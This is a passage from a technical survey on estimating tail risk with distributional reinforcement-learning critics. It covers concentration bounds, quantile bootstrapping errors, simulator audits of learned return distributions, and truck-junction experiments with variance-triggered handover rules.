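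Pariente and Indelman also give an upper bound that is easier to interpret. It moves a share $\epsilon = \sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/(2n)}$ of the probability to the worst possible cost $b$ and computes the CVaR of the result:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha \le \frac{\epsilon}{\alpha}\,b + \left(1-\frac{\epsilon}{\alpha}\right)\widehat{\mathrm{CVaR}}_{\alpha-\epsilon}.$$

With 10,000 outcomes and 95% confidence, $\epsilon$ is 1.2%. That is more than the whole 1% tail, so the bound equals the worst cost, $b$, and a rule that compared it with any limit below $b$ would hand over control in every state. The bound falls below $b$ only after about 15,000 outcomes, and reducing the share of the tail that is assigned the worst cost to a tenth takes 1.5 million. Pariente and Indelman describe this family of bounds as tighter than Brown's, but for this tail and this amount of data, Brown's limit on underestimates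 is more useful.

VaR is easier to estimate than CVaR. *Concentration bounds for empirical conditional value-at-risk* (Kolla, Prashanth and colleagues, 2018) bounds the error in VaR estimates without assuming anything about how heavy the tail is, but its CVaR bounds need such an assumption. Estimating VaR only requires counting how many outcomes lie above a given cost, while CVaR also depends on how large those outcomes are. The VaR bound still depends on how densely outcomes cluster around the VaR, because a small error in the count becomes a large error in cost where outcomes are sparse.

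Violation probabilities share this advantage. If the true probability is 1%, the share of violations among 10,000 outcomes has a standard error of 0.1 percentage points, however severe the violations are. The probability used in the chance rule is therefore easier to estimate than the CVaR used in the CVaR rule, because it ignores severity.

### Heavy tails and dependent outcomes

Many bounds assume a known maximum cost. Without one, the error depends more strongly on the tail level $\alpha$. Prashanth, Jagannathan and Kolla (2019), in *Concentration bounds for CVaR estimation*, prove bounds for costs with finite variance under which the error shrinks as $1/(\alpha\sqrt{n})$. Rivera Cardoso and Xu (2018), in *Risk-Averse Stochastic Convex Bandit*, had the same dependence, up to a logarithm, for costs between 0 and 1. Mansouri's rate shows that a smaller error is possible for such costs.

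In *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk*, Mulumudi, Aminian and colleagues (2026) consider heavier tails, assuming only that the average of $C^{1+\lambda}$ is finite for some $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. The error then shrinks as $n^{-\lambda/(1+\lambda)}/\alpha$, and they prove that no method can achieve a faster rate without stronger assumptions.

| Costs | Error shrinks as | Data to halve the error | Extra data for a 1% tail instead of 5% |
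|---|---|---|---|
| Known maximum (Mansouri) | $1/\sqrt{\alpha n}$ | 4 times | 5 times |
| Finite variance (Prashanth and colleagues) | $1/(\alpha\sqrt{n})$ | 4 times | 25 times |
| Heavy tail, $\lambda = 1/2$ (Mulumudi and colleagues) | $1/(\alpha n^{1/3})$ | 8 times | 125 times |

The standard way to handle heavy tails is to limit the influence of extreme observations, but those observations are the reason for having a handover rule. The estimator of Prashanth and colleagues leaves out costs above a cap that rises as data accumulate. Applied to action A with an error probability of 5%, it would leave out any cost of 100 among the first 576 outcomes. Mulumudi and colleagues combine a cap with a median over groups of data, which protects the estimate against corrupted records. But the median also discards a real disaster that appears in only a few of the groups, because it looks much like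 a corrupted record. Both methods reduce noise, but their estimates tend to be too low when data are scarce, which leads to missed handovers.

Mulumudi and colleagues also show that some instability is unavoidable. With heavy tails, one observation can reverse the choice between two options even when one is in fact clearly better. The probability of such a reversal falls only slowly as data accumulate.

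Outcomes from a running system are rarely independent. If the dependence fades exponentially over time, Mulumudi and colleagues find that $n$ outcomes give about as much information as $n/\log n$ independent ones, so 10,000 count as roughly 1,100. Ignoring dependence can make a confidence interval too narrow. In *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning for an Options Market Maker*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) trained a controller to hedge S&P 500 options and tested it on market data from 2018 to 2023. Its average loss in the worst 5% of 40-day test episodes was 2.5 points lower than with standard hedging. A confidence interval that treats the 1,386 starting dates as separate observations runs from 1.1 to 3.8 points, but episodes that start a day apart share almost all their market history. When Chen and colleagues instead resampled blocks of 63 trading days, which leaves about 22 blocks,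 the interval ran from −2.1 to 8.1 and included zero.

### How a quantile critic learns

The estimates so far use repeated outcomes of the same action in the same state. A critic for a robot or a truck may never encounter the same state twice, so it has to generalise from similar states, and it learns mostly from its own predictions. The bounds above therefore describe an easier estimation problem than a handover rule usually involves.

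Rowland, Dadashi and colleagues (2019), in *Statistics and Samples in Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, set out the mechanics. Each output $q$ of the critic has a quantile level $\tau$, and training minimises the quantile regression loss

$$L(q) = E\left[\left(\tau\,\mathbf{1}\{C>q\} + (1-\tau)\,\mathbf{1}\{C\le q\}\right)|C-q|\right].$$

For the 99% quantile of cost, $\tau$ is 0.99. An outcome above the estimate $q$ pushes it up with a weight of 0.99, and an outcome below pushes it down with a weight of 0.01. These balance when 1% of outcomes lie above $q$. Most updates therefore lower $q$ slightly, and only occasional large corrections raise it. If training includes no outcome above $q$ for a while, $q$ keeps falling.

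The learner does not wait for the end of the task to see the total cost. After a step with cost $c$ that leads to state $s'$, an update works as follows:

1. The critic predicts its $K$ quantiles $z_1, \dots, z_K$ for the next action in $s'$.
2. The learner forms $K$ targets $c + \gamma z_k$ and treats them as if they were observed outcomes.
3. It compares every output for the previous state and action with all $K$ targets and adjusts it by the loss above.

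This is called bootstrapping. It spreads information about a disaster backward to the states that precede it, along with any error in the predictions.

The number of outputs also matters. Chen and colleagues use critics with 99 outputs, at levels from 1% to 99%. They note that the worst 1% then contains a single quantile, so CVaR at that level is the same as VaR apart from a constant factor, and for this reason they did not train a separate controller for it. For action A, the 99% quantile is 10, so a handover rule with a limit of 40 would miss the risk even if every output were perfect. With 200 outputs at the midpoints of equal slices of probability, the top two would be 10 and 100, which average to 55. But there would still have to be enough data to estimate them, and the top output would depend on one outcome in 400.

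### Why quantiles do not pass backward exactly

Bootstrapped quantiles can be wrong even with unlimited data. Rowland and colleagues prove this with a small example that uses rewards, so the low end is the bad tail. A state $x_0$ gives no reward and leads to $x_1$ or $x_2$ with equal probability. Both of these states give a random reward and end the task. The critic stores $K$ quantiles for each state, at levels $\frac{1}{2K}, \frac{3}{2K}$ and so on.

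In one version, the reward at $x_1$ is uniform between 0 and 1, and the reward at $x_2$ is uniform between $1/K$ and $1+1/K$. The lowest stored quantile at $x_0$ should then be $\gamma/K$, because returns from $x_0$ fall below that value only through $x_1$, with probability $\frac12 \cdot \frac1K = \frac{1}{2K}$.

In the other version, the rewards in each state take only $K$ values, exactly the quantiles stored in the first version. The critic's entries for $x_1$ and $x_2$ are therefore the same in both. But Rowland and colleagues give the lowest quantile at $x_0$ in this version as $3\gamma/(2K)$. Every value from $\gamma/(2K)$ to $3\gamma/(2K)$ satisfies the definition, and they take the upper end. Defining VaR as the lowest such value gives $\gamma/(2K)$. Neither equals the true value in the first version, $\gamma/K$. With ten quantiles and no discounting, that true value is 0.10, but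 the critic computes 0.15 or 0.05, depending on the convention, because it treats its stored quantiles as the only possible outcomes.

Rowland and colleagues call a set of statistics Bellman closed if its values in one state can be computed exactly from its values in the next states, together with the rewards and the discount. The mean and variance together are Bellman closed, but quantiles are not. A critic can therefore, in principle, learn a variance exactly by bootstrapping, but not a VaR or a CVaR from a fixed list of quantiles. This is an argument for variance triggers that is easy to overlook because of their other faults.

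More outputs help on average. For rewards between $-R$ and $R$, Rowland and colleagues bound the average error over all $K$ quantiles by

$$\frac{2R(5-2\gamma)}{(1-\gamma)^2 K}.$$

This bound is weak when the horizon is long. With $R=1$ and a discount of 0.99, returns lie between −100 and 100, but the bound for 200 outputs is 302, which exceeds the full range of 200. Reducing it to 2, or 1% of the range, takes about 30,000 outputs. The bound also limits only the average error across outputs, so the error in the tail can be much larger. If the average error over 100 outputs is 0.1, the one output that a worst-1% rule uses could be off by 10.

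### Attempts to reduce the error

One remedy is to reconstruct a plausible set of outcomes from the stored statistics before using them to update earlier states. Rowland and colleagues developed this for expectiles, which resemble quantiles but also depend on how far outcomes lie from the estimate. In a chain of states, the learned distributions collapsed to a single point without the reconstruction, but stayed close to the truth over many steps when it was used. The same method greatly reduced the error of a smoothed form of quantiles that critics often use in practice. It requires solving an optimisation problem at every update.

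In *Variance Control for Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, Kuang, Zhu and colleagues (2023) separate the error caused by using a limited number of quantiles from the errors caused by training on small batches of data. Adding quantiles can remove the first but not the others. The researchers point out that the quantile estimates at the tails are the least stable because tail data are sparse. They combine the quantiles into a less noisy estimate of the average return, which improves the choice of actions, but a handover rule needs an estimate of the tail itself.

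Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Quantile Geometry Regularization for Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, find that repeated bootstrapping can narrow the learned distribution towards its mean, and that the smoothed loss makes this worse. In its simplest form, their correction adds $\epsilon(2\tau-1)$ to the target of the quantile at level $\tau$, where $\epsilon$ shrinks during training. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, the target for the 99% quantile rises by 0.098 and the target for the 1% quantile falls by as much, so the average stays the same. Their method outperformed other quantile-based learners in Atari games and a risk-sensitive navigation task. For setting a threshold, though, a wider distribution is not necessarily more accurate. The correction depends on the quantile level and the stage of training but not on the state, so it widens distributions that were already right as well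 as those that had become too narrow.

### From errors to misfires

To estimate how often errors cause false handovers, we can use a simple model in which each estimate equals the true risk plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. If the true risk is $2\sigma$ below the threshold, the estimate still exceeds the threshold 2.3% of the time. Over 100 steps with independent errors, the chance of at least one false handover is $1 - 0.977^{100}$, or 90%. For that chance to fall to 5%, the true risk would have to be about $3.3\sigma$ below the threshold.

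Independent errors are an extreme case, since successive states are similar and the same network evaluates them all. If the error changed only every ten steps, the chance of a false handover in 100 steps would be 21%. If it stayed the same throughout, the chance would be 2.3%, but any false handover would last the whole episode. Correlation bunches false alarms together without changing their expected number, which is 2.3 per 100 steps in every case.

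Correlated errors make missed handovers more likely. If the true risk stays $1\sigma$ above the threshold for five steps, a single estimate falls below the threshold with probability 16%. All five estimates fall below it with probability only 0.01% when their errors are independent, but with probability 16% when the same error persists throughout.

Dangerous steps are also rare, so most alarms are false even if the critic is quite good. Suppose that 1 step in 1,000 is truly above the threshold and the rule catches 95% of those, while every other step lies $2\sigma$ below the threshold. In 100,000 steps, the rule catches 95 of the 100 dangerous ones. It also fires on 2.3% of the 99,900 safe ones, which is 2,273 false handovers, so only 4% of all handovers are warranted.

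Moving the trigger point trades one kind of misfire for the other:

| Trigger point | Dangerous steps caught | False handovers per 100,000 steps | Share of handovers warranted |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1\sigma$ below the threshold | 99.6% | 15,850 | 0.6% |
| At the threshold | 95% | 2,273 | 4% |
| $1\sigma$ above the threshold | 74% | 135 | 35% |

The first row shows the effect of a confidence margin, which adds $\sigma$ to each estimate in case it is too low. The margin catches 4.6 more of the 100 dangerous steps but causes over 13,000 extra false handovers. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how harmful a collision is compared with an unnecessary stop. These figures come from far from the centre of the Gaussian model, where it is least reliable, so calibration methods set the threshold from recorded errors.

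### Why the highest estimates are the most mistaken

A critic whose risk estimates are right on average in every kind of state can still overestimate risk on average when it triggers a handover. This happens because an estimate can cross the threshold when the true risk is high or when the critic has overestimated it.

Suppose the true CVaR is Gaussian across states, with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 5, and the critic's estimate adds Gaussian noise with the same standard deviation. When the critic estimates 24, the true value is on average 17, halfway back to the mean. With a threshold of 20, about 80% of handovers at that estimate are false, meaning the true CVaR is below the threshold. Across all states, the rule hands over control in 7.9%, although the true CVaR exceeds 20 in 2.3%.

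If the controller can choose between actions, a rule that checks every available action, like the one in *Action-Conditioned Risk Gating for Safety-Critical Control under Partial Observability*, will tend to find those whose risk the critic has underestimated. Suppose ten actions all have a true risk $1\sigma$ above the threshold. If the errors are independent, each action has a 16% chance of looking safe, but there is an 82% chance that at least one does. The rule then permits that action instead of handing over control.

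Training has the same effect if the task policy learns to choose actions with good tail estimates. Chen and colleagues guard against this by using two critics and taking the more pessimistic estimate of each quantile. If both estimates are unbiased with independent Gaussian noise, the result is on average $0.56\sigma$ too pessimistic. That offsets some of the bias from selection but also adds false handovers in states where no selection took place.

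### Bias, averaging and repeated alarms

Bias, unlike noise, persists from one estimate to the next. More data or more estimates reduce noise, but they don't correct the bias of a critic whose only output for the worst 1% is a VaR. Designers can cancel a bias that is the same everywhere by moving the threshold. But if risk estimates are too low only in dangerous states, perhaps because training included few disasters, a threshold low enough to catch the danger will also stop the system in safe states.

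Averaging several estimates reduces noise without moving the trigger point. The mean of four estimates with independent errors has half the standard deviation of a single estimate. In the example above, false alarms on safe steps would fall from 2.3% to 0.003%, and the rule would catch 99.95% of dangerous steps instead of 95%. But if the four estimates come from the last four steps, the average lags behind a sudden danger. The probability of a handover is only 1.5% at the first dangerous step, 36% at the second and 93% at the third. With one-second steps, a truck at 15 metres per second travels 30 metres between the first and the third. Averaging over four separately trained networks avoids this delay, but the networks share training data and therefore some of their errors. If half the variance is common to all the networks, four of them reduce the standard deviation by only 21%, and no number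 of networks can reduce it by more than 29%.

The designers could instead require several alarms in a row before a handover. If errors are independent, requiring three cuts the chance of a false handover in 100 safe steps from 90% to about 0.1%. However, the rule cannot trigger a handover before the third dangerous step, and it has an 86% chance of doing so then. It misses any danger that lasts only two steps. If errors persist from step to step, three alarms give no more information than one, so waiting for them does not reduce false handovers.

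## Audits of learned return distributions against simulated outcomes

The errors described so far follow from mathematics and invented numbers, so researchers must measure how large they are in a trained critic. In a simulator, a researcher can save the complete state, restart from it thousands of times, and compare the actual returns with the distribution the critic predicted.

In July 2026, Prasad compared learned return distributions with simulated outcomes for 33 trained agents and three types of critic. QR-DQN predicts the return at fixed quantile levels, C51 spreads probability over a fixed grid of returns, and IQN predicts the return at any quantile level it receives as input. The agents played Breakout, Seaquest and Asterix in MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games. The games have several sources of randomness, including a 10% chance at each step that the game repeats the previous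 action instead of the one the agent chose.

### How the audit tests a prediction

For each agent, Prasad collected 2,000 states from play and audited 49 of them. Each audit covered the two actions with the highest predicted average return. Prasad tested each action 2,000 times by restoring a saved copy of the game, forcing the action, and letting the agent play on until the game ended or 1,000 steps had passed.

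The audit concentrates on predictions that could change a cautious user's decision. It measures them by the excess

$$\Delta = W_1(Z_1,Z_2) - \left|E[Z_1]-E[Z_2]\right|,$$

where $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ are the returns of the two actions and $W_1$ is the average distance between their matching quantiles. If one action is at least as good at every quantile, all these distances point the same way and $\Delta$ is zero. A positive $\Delta$ means that each action is better in some part of the distribution, so the choice involves a risk trade-off. Actions A and B from the earlier example have an average quantile distance of 0.65 and means that differ by 0.25, so their excess is 0.40.

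Prasad ranked each agent's states by predicted excess and drew seven states from each of seven bands of the ranking. The 14 states per agent from the top two bands, which cover the top 2% of the ranking, have the strongest predicted trade-offs. A predicted trade-off counts as confirmed if the excess in the simulated returns is larger than chance would produce between two halves of the returns for a single action. It counts as refuted if the predicted excess is larger than the simulated returns could plausibly support. Many weak predictions are neither confirmed nor refuted. The tests could typically detect real trade-offs of about 0.07 or more.

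### Two mistakes that produced wrong audits

In the first version of Prasad's audit, all the predicted risk appeared to be false. Copying the game had also copied its random number generator, so every restart had the same outcome and the "true" distribution was a single point. The program gave no error message, and Prasad noticed the problem only because a game with random arrivals was behaving deterministically. The final audit gives every copy a new random seed.

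The second version erred in the opposite direction. Two finite samples from the same distribution never match exactly, so their measured excess is above zero even when there is no trade-off. With 200 restarts, this noise averaged about 0.07 in one highly variable Breakout state and exceeded 0.22 one time in twenty. Prasad counted any excess above 0.05 as real, so noise alone "confirmed" two thirds of the claims. Using ten times as many restarts reduces the noise to about a third. Anyone who checks a handover threshold in a simulator can make either mistake.

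### What the audit found

Most of the strongest claims were false for all three types of critic, except for IQN in Asterix:

| Strongest claims refuted | Breakout | Seaquest | Asterix |
|---|---|---|---|
| QR-DQN | 84% | 84% | 66% |
| C51 | 81% | 95% | 57% |
| IQN | 64% | 79% | 40% |

The audit confirmed none of the claims in the 735 QR-DQN states or in the 882 states for the other two critics. For QR-DQN, the average correlation between predicted and true excess ranged from −0.04 to 0.02 across games.

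The refutation rates partly reflect the size of the claims, because the tests can refute a claim only if it is large enough. The audit refuted 5% to 20% of the weaker QR-DQN claims, but this doesn't mean they were more accurate. To separate size from accuracy, Prasad shuffled each agent's predictions among its audited states and repeated the tests. The audit refuted 79% of the strongest claims before shuffling and 81% after. The critics therefore did no better than chance at matching their strongest claims to states, which is a more serious failing than the refutation rates.

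In a fifth of the top-ranked Breakout states, the ball was already lost and all 2,000 simulated futures gave the same return. The critic still predicted wide distributions for these states, with an excess of up to 0.44. Since the true variance is zero, any handover triggered by the width of the prediction would be a false alarm.

Longer training did not lower the refutation rate. In Breakout, the rate was 81% after 500,000 steps and 83% after three million, while the score rose from 8.6 to 14.4. Agents with higher scores did not make better claims either. When one agent made a strong claim, agents that differed only in their random seed typically reproduced just 3.8% of its size. Prasad concludes that the false risk comes from the training process, in which critics learn from their own predictions while the policy keeps changing.

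Prasad also audited a pretrained QR-DQN agent on the full Atari version of Breakout and refuted all 14 of its strongest predictions. This evidence is weaker because the agent had trained without the random action repeats used in the audit.

### A test with known risks

An audit may confirm nothing because it is unable to, so Prasad built RiskyGrid, a ten-step corridor, as a check. At each step the agent chooses between a certain reward of 0.5 and a gamble that is equally likely to pay 0.5 plus a stake or 0.5 minus it. The agent can see the stake, which ranges from 0 to 2. Both choices have the same average reward, so every stake above zero creates a trade-off of known size.

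Here the same audit confirmed 143 of 147 claims (97%). The other four were in states with a stake of zero. The correlation between predicted and true excess was 0.92. In a version with stakes as low as 0.05, the audit still confirmed at least 96% of the real trade-offs at every level.

The test therefore works, and the critic can work too. In RiskyGrid the risk is visible and follows directly from the action, whereas in the MinAtar games choosing between the top two actions involves little real trade-off, so training noise dominates the prediction. A truck at a blind junction falls between these cases, because the danger depends strongly on the action but is rare and partly hidden. Prasad has no control environment for faint risks tied to the environment's dynamics, so we can't tell from the audit how a critic would do there.

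### Following the critic's advice

Prasad also tested whether the critic's CVaR would lead to safer choices. The test used the top-ranked states where the restarts showed that the two actions differed significantly in the average of their worst 10% of returns. Such a difference doesn't imply a trade-off, because one action may be better throughout.

In Breakout, choosing by QR-DQN's CVaR gave the safer action in 81% of these states, compared with 44% when choosing by its predicted average. In Seaquest, CVaR gave the safer action in 34% and the average in 63%, and the CVaR choices lost about twice as much tail return. In Asterix, the CVaR choices were right about half the time. C51's CVaR did worse than its average in all three games. Each comparison rests on only 14 to 35 states, but Prasad found no way to tell from the critic alone whether relying on it would help or harm.

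If one action is better at every quantile, it has both the higher average and the better CVaR, so a critic with accurate averages would nearly always pick it. The 44% rate for the average in Breakout suggests that the predicted averages were often in the wrong order too.

### Repairs that did not work

The first of three remedies Prasad tried was to train QR-DQN to choose actions by the CVaR of its worst 25% of returns. The audit still refuted 88% to 98% of the strongest claims and confirmed none.

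Prasad trained an ensemble of five networks on the same experience and averaged their quantiles, which helped a little. Compared with a single network, the ensemble reduced the refutation rate from 95% to 81% in Breakout and from 95% to 57% in Asterix, but only from 100% to 98% in Seaquest. The audit confirmed eight claims in Breakout and none in the other games.

Prasad recalibrated the critic by fitting the best increasing function from predicted to true excess on some of the states and applying it to the rest. In RiskyGrid, the corrected critic still identified 98% to 99% of the real trade-offs, and none of its claims were refuted. In the MinAtar games, the correction shrank the strongest claims to between 12% and 22% of their size, and the critic no longer identified any real trade-offs. It passed the audit because it predicted almost no risk differences, so a well-calibrated critic can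 still be useless for deciding when to hand over control.

The network can fit the true distributions, as it did when Prasad trained it on them directly, but a working system does not have them. Prasad also tried to recognise false claims from 13 features of the predicted distributions, but this worked no better than distrusting the largest claims.

### Why the audit says little about missed handovers

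A CVaR handover rule compares one action's estimated cost with a fixed limit, whereas the audit compares two actions, so an error that affects both equally leaves the excess unchanged. A critic that underestimates both costs by 20 can pass the audit perfectly and still miss a handover. The audit also used ordinary game returns rather than a separate cost signal for harm.

The results of Prasad's audit are more relevant to false handovers than to missed ones. The critics predicted differences in risk that did not exist, so a handover rule based on those predictions would sometimes stop a system for no reason. The games had so few real trade-offs that the audit could hardly test whether the critics would miss one. Measuring missed handovers would require a task with real but rare disasters and enough restarts to observe them. Computing cost may not be the main obstacle, at least for small simulators,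 since the whole audit used less than $9 of processor time.

### Getting the order right and the size wrong

In *Quantile-Coupled Flow Matching for Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, Groom, Darvariu and colleagues (2026) measured tail errors directly. Some of their critic networks use flow matching, which learns to move random starting numbers step by step until they are distributed like the returns. Their own method, FlowIQN, sorts the starting numbers and the returns during training, so that low starting numbers lead to low returns. An otherwise identical "uncoupled" version pairs them at random, which blurs together separate peaks in the distribution.

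In a small machine-replacement problem, the goal was to maximize the average of the worst 10% of returns. The tail error is the average distance between the predicted and true quantiles in that worst 10%, measured in the state where the decision is made.

| Critic | Tail error | Runs that found the best policy |
|---|---|---|
| C51 | 1.3 | 6 of 6 |
| IQN | 5.3 | 6 of 6 |
| FlowIQN | 7.8–8.3 | 5 of 6 |
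| Value Flows, an earlier flow critic | 8.6 | 5 of 6 |
| Uncoupled flow | 48.1–49.4 | 0 of 6 |

When returns are written as costs, the CVaR is 18.5 for the best policy and 20.1 for the policy that ignores risk. Most critics found the better policy even though their tail errors were several times the 1.6 difference. This is probably because the errors for the two actions mostly had the same sign, so they cancelled in the comparison.

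Estimation errors do not cancel when a rule compares one estimate with a fixed limit. A limit of 19 should permit the best policy and stop the other. If the estimate can be wrong by 8, a true value of 18.5 may be estimated anywhere from 10.5 to 26.5, so the rule may permit or stop the policy. Choosing between actions only requires estimates that rank them correctly, but applying a threshold also requires the estimated values to be accurate. *Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025) draws a similar distinction between reward critics, which only need to rank actions correctly, and cost critics, whose underestimates can make a policy unsafe.

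Even the successful critic in RiskyGrid compressed the size of the risks, though it ranked them correctly. A handover rule with a fixed limit would therefore have triggered too rarely for large risks. Recalibration can correct this distortion because the ranking is intact.

An agent can succeed at a task even when its predicted return distribution has large errors. Groom and colleagues tested critics on a simulated manipulation task, using 1,578 state-action pairs with 200 restarts for each. They kept the policy fixed because a critic that correctly predicts a weak policy's returns would look wrong if compared with a stronger policy's returns. C51 was the most accurate, with a typical error of 12.2, followed by IQN at 16.7, FlowIQN at 18.6 and Value Flows at 54.2. Yet agents trained with Value Flows and IQN completed 63% and 64% of one group of block-moving tasks. These agents chose actions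 by the average predicted return, so errors in the shape of the distribution may have mattered little.

FlowIQN can also underestimate tail risk, which could cause missed handovers, when the next state is random and the data show only one successor at a time. In that case, the critic learns the average of the possible successors' return quantiles. Suppose 1 transition in 100 leads to a state where a crash is certain, with a loss of 100, and the others lead to no loss. The average is then 1 at every quantile, so the estimated worst-1% CVaR is 1 instead of 100. Groom and colleagues note that this does not affect their robot benchmarks, which are deterministic, and suggest sampling several successors where possible.

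A safety critic's output may not be in units that a designer can interpret. *EigenSafe* (2025) argues that common critics based on control theory are not calibrated to the probability that the system stays safe. One example is the critic in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (Keswani, Kumar and colleagues, 2026). It learns from a signal that is −1 in safe states and 25 at a violation, and it classes a state as unsafe if its estimate is above zero. In a random environment, the estimate is roughly $-1+26p$, where $p$ is the discounted probability of a violation under the safest actions in the data. The threshold of zero then corresponds to a probability of 3.8%. With a violation signal of 99 instead of 25, it would correspond to 1%.

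### Critics that underestimate cost

Critics that estimate average cost provide more direct evidence on missed handovers. In *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025) compared the estimates from two standard methods, CPO and PID Lagrangian, with the average discounted cost over 1,000 simulated episodes. In several environments, the estimates were consistently and significantly too low during training. The cause is the selection effect described earlier, which begins here when a policy violates its cost limit and training moves it towards actions with low estimated costs.

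Gao and colleagues reduce the bias by storing unsafe states in a memory and adding an extra cost near them. *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) instead trains several cost critics and estimates cost as their mean plus a multiple of their standard deviation. In its experiments, this estimate was approximately an upper bound on the true cost. Both works concern average cost, so they do not show how large the error in a CVaR estimate would be. But a handover rule that relied on critics with this bias would tend to trigger too late or not at all.

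*Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) tested a chance rule on a quadcopter, with a safety critic trained on recorded data and a recovery policy as the fallback. The system failed in 50% of runs, about the same as the original controller's 52% collision rate, although the predicted risk stayed low. The researchers suspect that the recovery policy chose actions unlike any in the data, for which the critic's estimates were unreliable.

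A correct warning can also come too late. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) compared its safety critic with SafeFall, an existing failure predictor, in tests that disturbed a robot. The two had similar accuracy in most cases, but on flat ground the critic predicted failures 30 steps ahead on average and SafeFall 12. On uneven ground the figures were 25 and 17. If a fallback needs 20 steps, SafeFall's warnings would often come too late, and an accuracy score would not show this.

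### Training loss is not a substitute for an audit

Designers without a restartable simulator might judge a critic by how well it fits its training targets. Keswani, Jain and Bhattacharyya (2026) prove in *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* that if the root mean square error over all quantiles is $\delta$, the CVaR error for the worst fraction $\alpha$ of outcomes is at most $\delta/\sqrt{\alpha}$. The bound is $1.4\delta$ for the worst 50%, the tail they used, and $10\delta$ for the worst 1%. In principle, a designer could lower the threshold by the bound to guard against missed handovers.

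But calculating $\delta$ requires the true distribution, so they left the threshold unchanged and cited the critic's low training loss as a sign that $\delta$ was small. That inference is weak because the targets are bootstrapped, so the loss can be small while the tail error is large. Their method does have one safeguard, which is to adjust the penalty for unsafe behaviour using the costs of recent episodes instead of the critic's estimates.

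The same work shows that the choice of training algorithm can affect a tail critic. The method adds random noise to the updates of its reward critics, which aids exploration. When the researchers did the same to the cost critic, training became less stable. A simulated walking robot no longer stayed consistently safe late in training, and cost estimates for a running one oscillated more and converged more slowly. The researchers attribute this to noise in the tail quantiles. They did not compare the CVaR estimates with true values, so the explanation is plausible but untested.

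### Adding disagreement to the tail

An older approach makes the tail estimate more pessimistic when critics disagree. *RACER* (Stachowicz and Levine, 2024) trained an ensemble of distributional critics for fast off-road driving and pooled their predictions into one distribution before calculating the CVaR. Prasad averaged the critics' quantiles instead, which can give a different result. Suppose four critics predict no cost and a fifth predicts a 10% chance of a rollover that costs 100. The pooled distribution gives the rollover a probability of 2%, so its worst-1% CVaR is 100, while averaging the quantiles gives 20. For the worst 10%, both methods give 20, so the benefit of pooling depends on the tail level.

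In one of Stachowicz and Levine's simulated rollovers, only one critic in the ensemble predicted the failure. The average predicted return stayed high, but the CVaR became much worse. During 250,000 training steps on flat ground, their full method had 69 rollovers, compared with 122 when they removed its treatment of epistemic uncertainty. On bumpy ground, it had 100 instead of 165. The full method reached a final speed of 6.8 metres per second on flat ground, compared with 6.1 for the reduced version, and both reached 4.6 on bumpy ground. Their system used the CVaR to train the policy and gradually raise the speed limit, not to hand over control, and they counted crashes without checking whether the CVaR was accurate.

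Pooling also preserves false predictions of risk. In Prasad's audit, agents with different random seeds predicted different risks that did not exist, and a pooled tail could include all of them. Pooling should therefore reduce missed handovers but increase false ones. Neither work measured how many false handovers pooling would add for each missed handover it prevented.

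## Simulation and robot experiments with handover rules

A system with an accurate critic is still unsafe if the threshold is too loose or the fallback cannot handle the situations it takes over. Tests of complete systems show how often the combined policy fails and how much the handovers delay the task or reduce reward.

### A truck that stops when returns vary too much

Hoel and colleagues tested their junction controller for a truck in dense traffic in 2021. A new car appears every two seconds on average, and the controller cannot detect whether that car will turn off or drive straight on. Once a second, the controller makes the truck stop, keep its speed or accelerate towards 15 metres per second. The variance of the predicted return triggers the fallback, which is to stop. The simulated cars never brake for the truck, which makes collisions more common than on a real road and differences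 between settings easier to see. The researchers trained the controller five times and tested each version on the same 1,000 crossings.

| Threshold $\sigma_a$ | Collisions | Crossing time | Extra time per collision prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.7% | 33.0 s | – |
| 4 | 0.9% | 33.5 s | 1 minute |
| 3 | 0.5% | 34.7 s | 5 minutes |
| 2 | 0.2% | 39.2 s | 25 minutes |
| 1 | 0.0% | 61.2 s | 3 hours |

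The last column compares each row with the one above it. For example, tightening the threshold from 2 to 1 adds 22 seconds to every crossing and prevents two collisions per 1,000 crossings, which is about three hours of added waiting per collision prevented. The figures are rough, since crossing times differ by a second or more between training runs, but the trend is far larger than that variation. The average of 61.2 seconds may also include trucks that never crossed, because an episode ends after 100 seconds whether or not the truck has crossed.

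In one test, a car approaches slowly because the car in front of it has just turned off. The truck's controller predicts that the approaching car will probably turn as well, so its preferred action is to go. It also predicts a small chance of a collision, and the variance is 12. With $\sigma_a = 3$, the variance limit is 9, so the truck stops and avoids the collision. With $\sigma_a = 4$, the limit is 16 and the truck drives on.

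The strictest threshold probably also stops the truck when only the waiting time is uncertain. A safe crossing that takes 5 or 12 seconds with equal probability has a variance of about 1.4, above the limit for $\sigma_a = 1$. These stops may explain part of the jump to 61.2 seconds.

Hoel and colleagues also trained controllers to choose actions by CVaR, with no handover. With a tail level of 50%, the truck collided in 0.6% of crossings and took 37.0 seconds; at 10%, it collided in 0.2% and took 45.0 seconds. The variance rule reached the same 0.2% in 39.2 seconds, so it added about half as much time. But 0.2% is only about ten collisions in 5,000 crossings, so the two methods may not be equally safe.

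The handover rule is also easier to adjust, because designers can change $\sigma_a$ after training, while each new tail level requires a new training run. Hoel and colleagues explain why with an example of an agent that chooses by CVaR but uses a critic trained for a risk-neutral policy. The agent passes up a guaranteed return of 1 for a guaranteed return of 0, because the critic's estimates are based on later accepting a gamble that the agent would refuse under CVaR. A CVaR handover rule would have to avoid the same mismatch between critic and policy.

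### A second threshold for unfamiliar traffic

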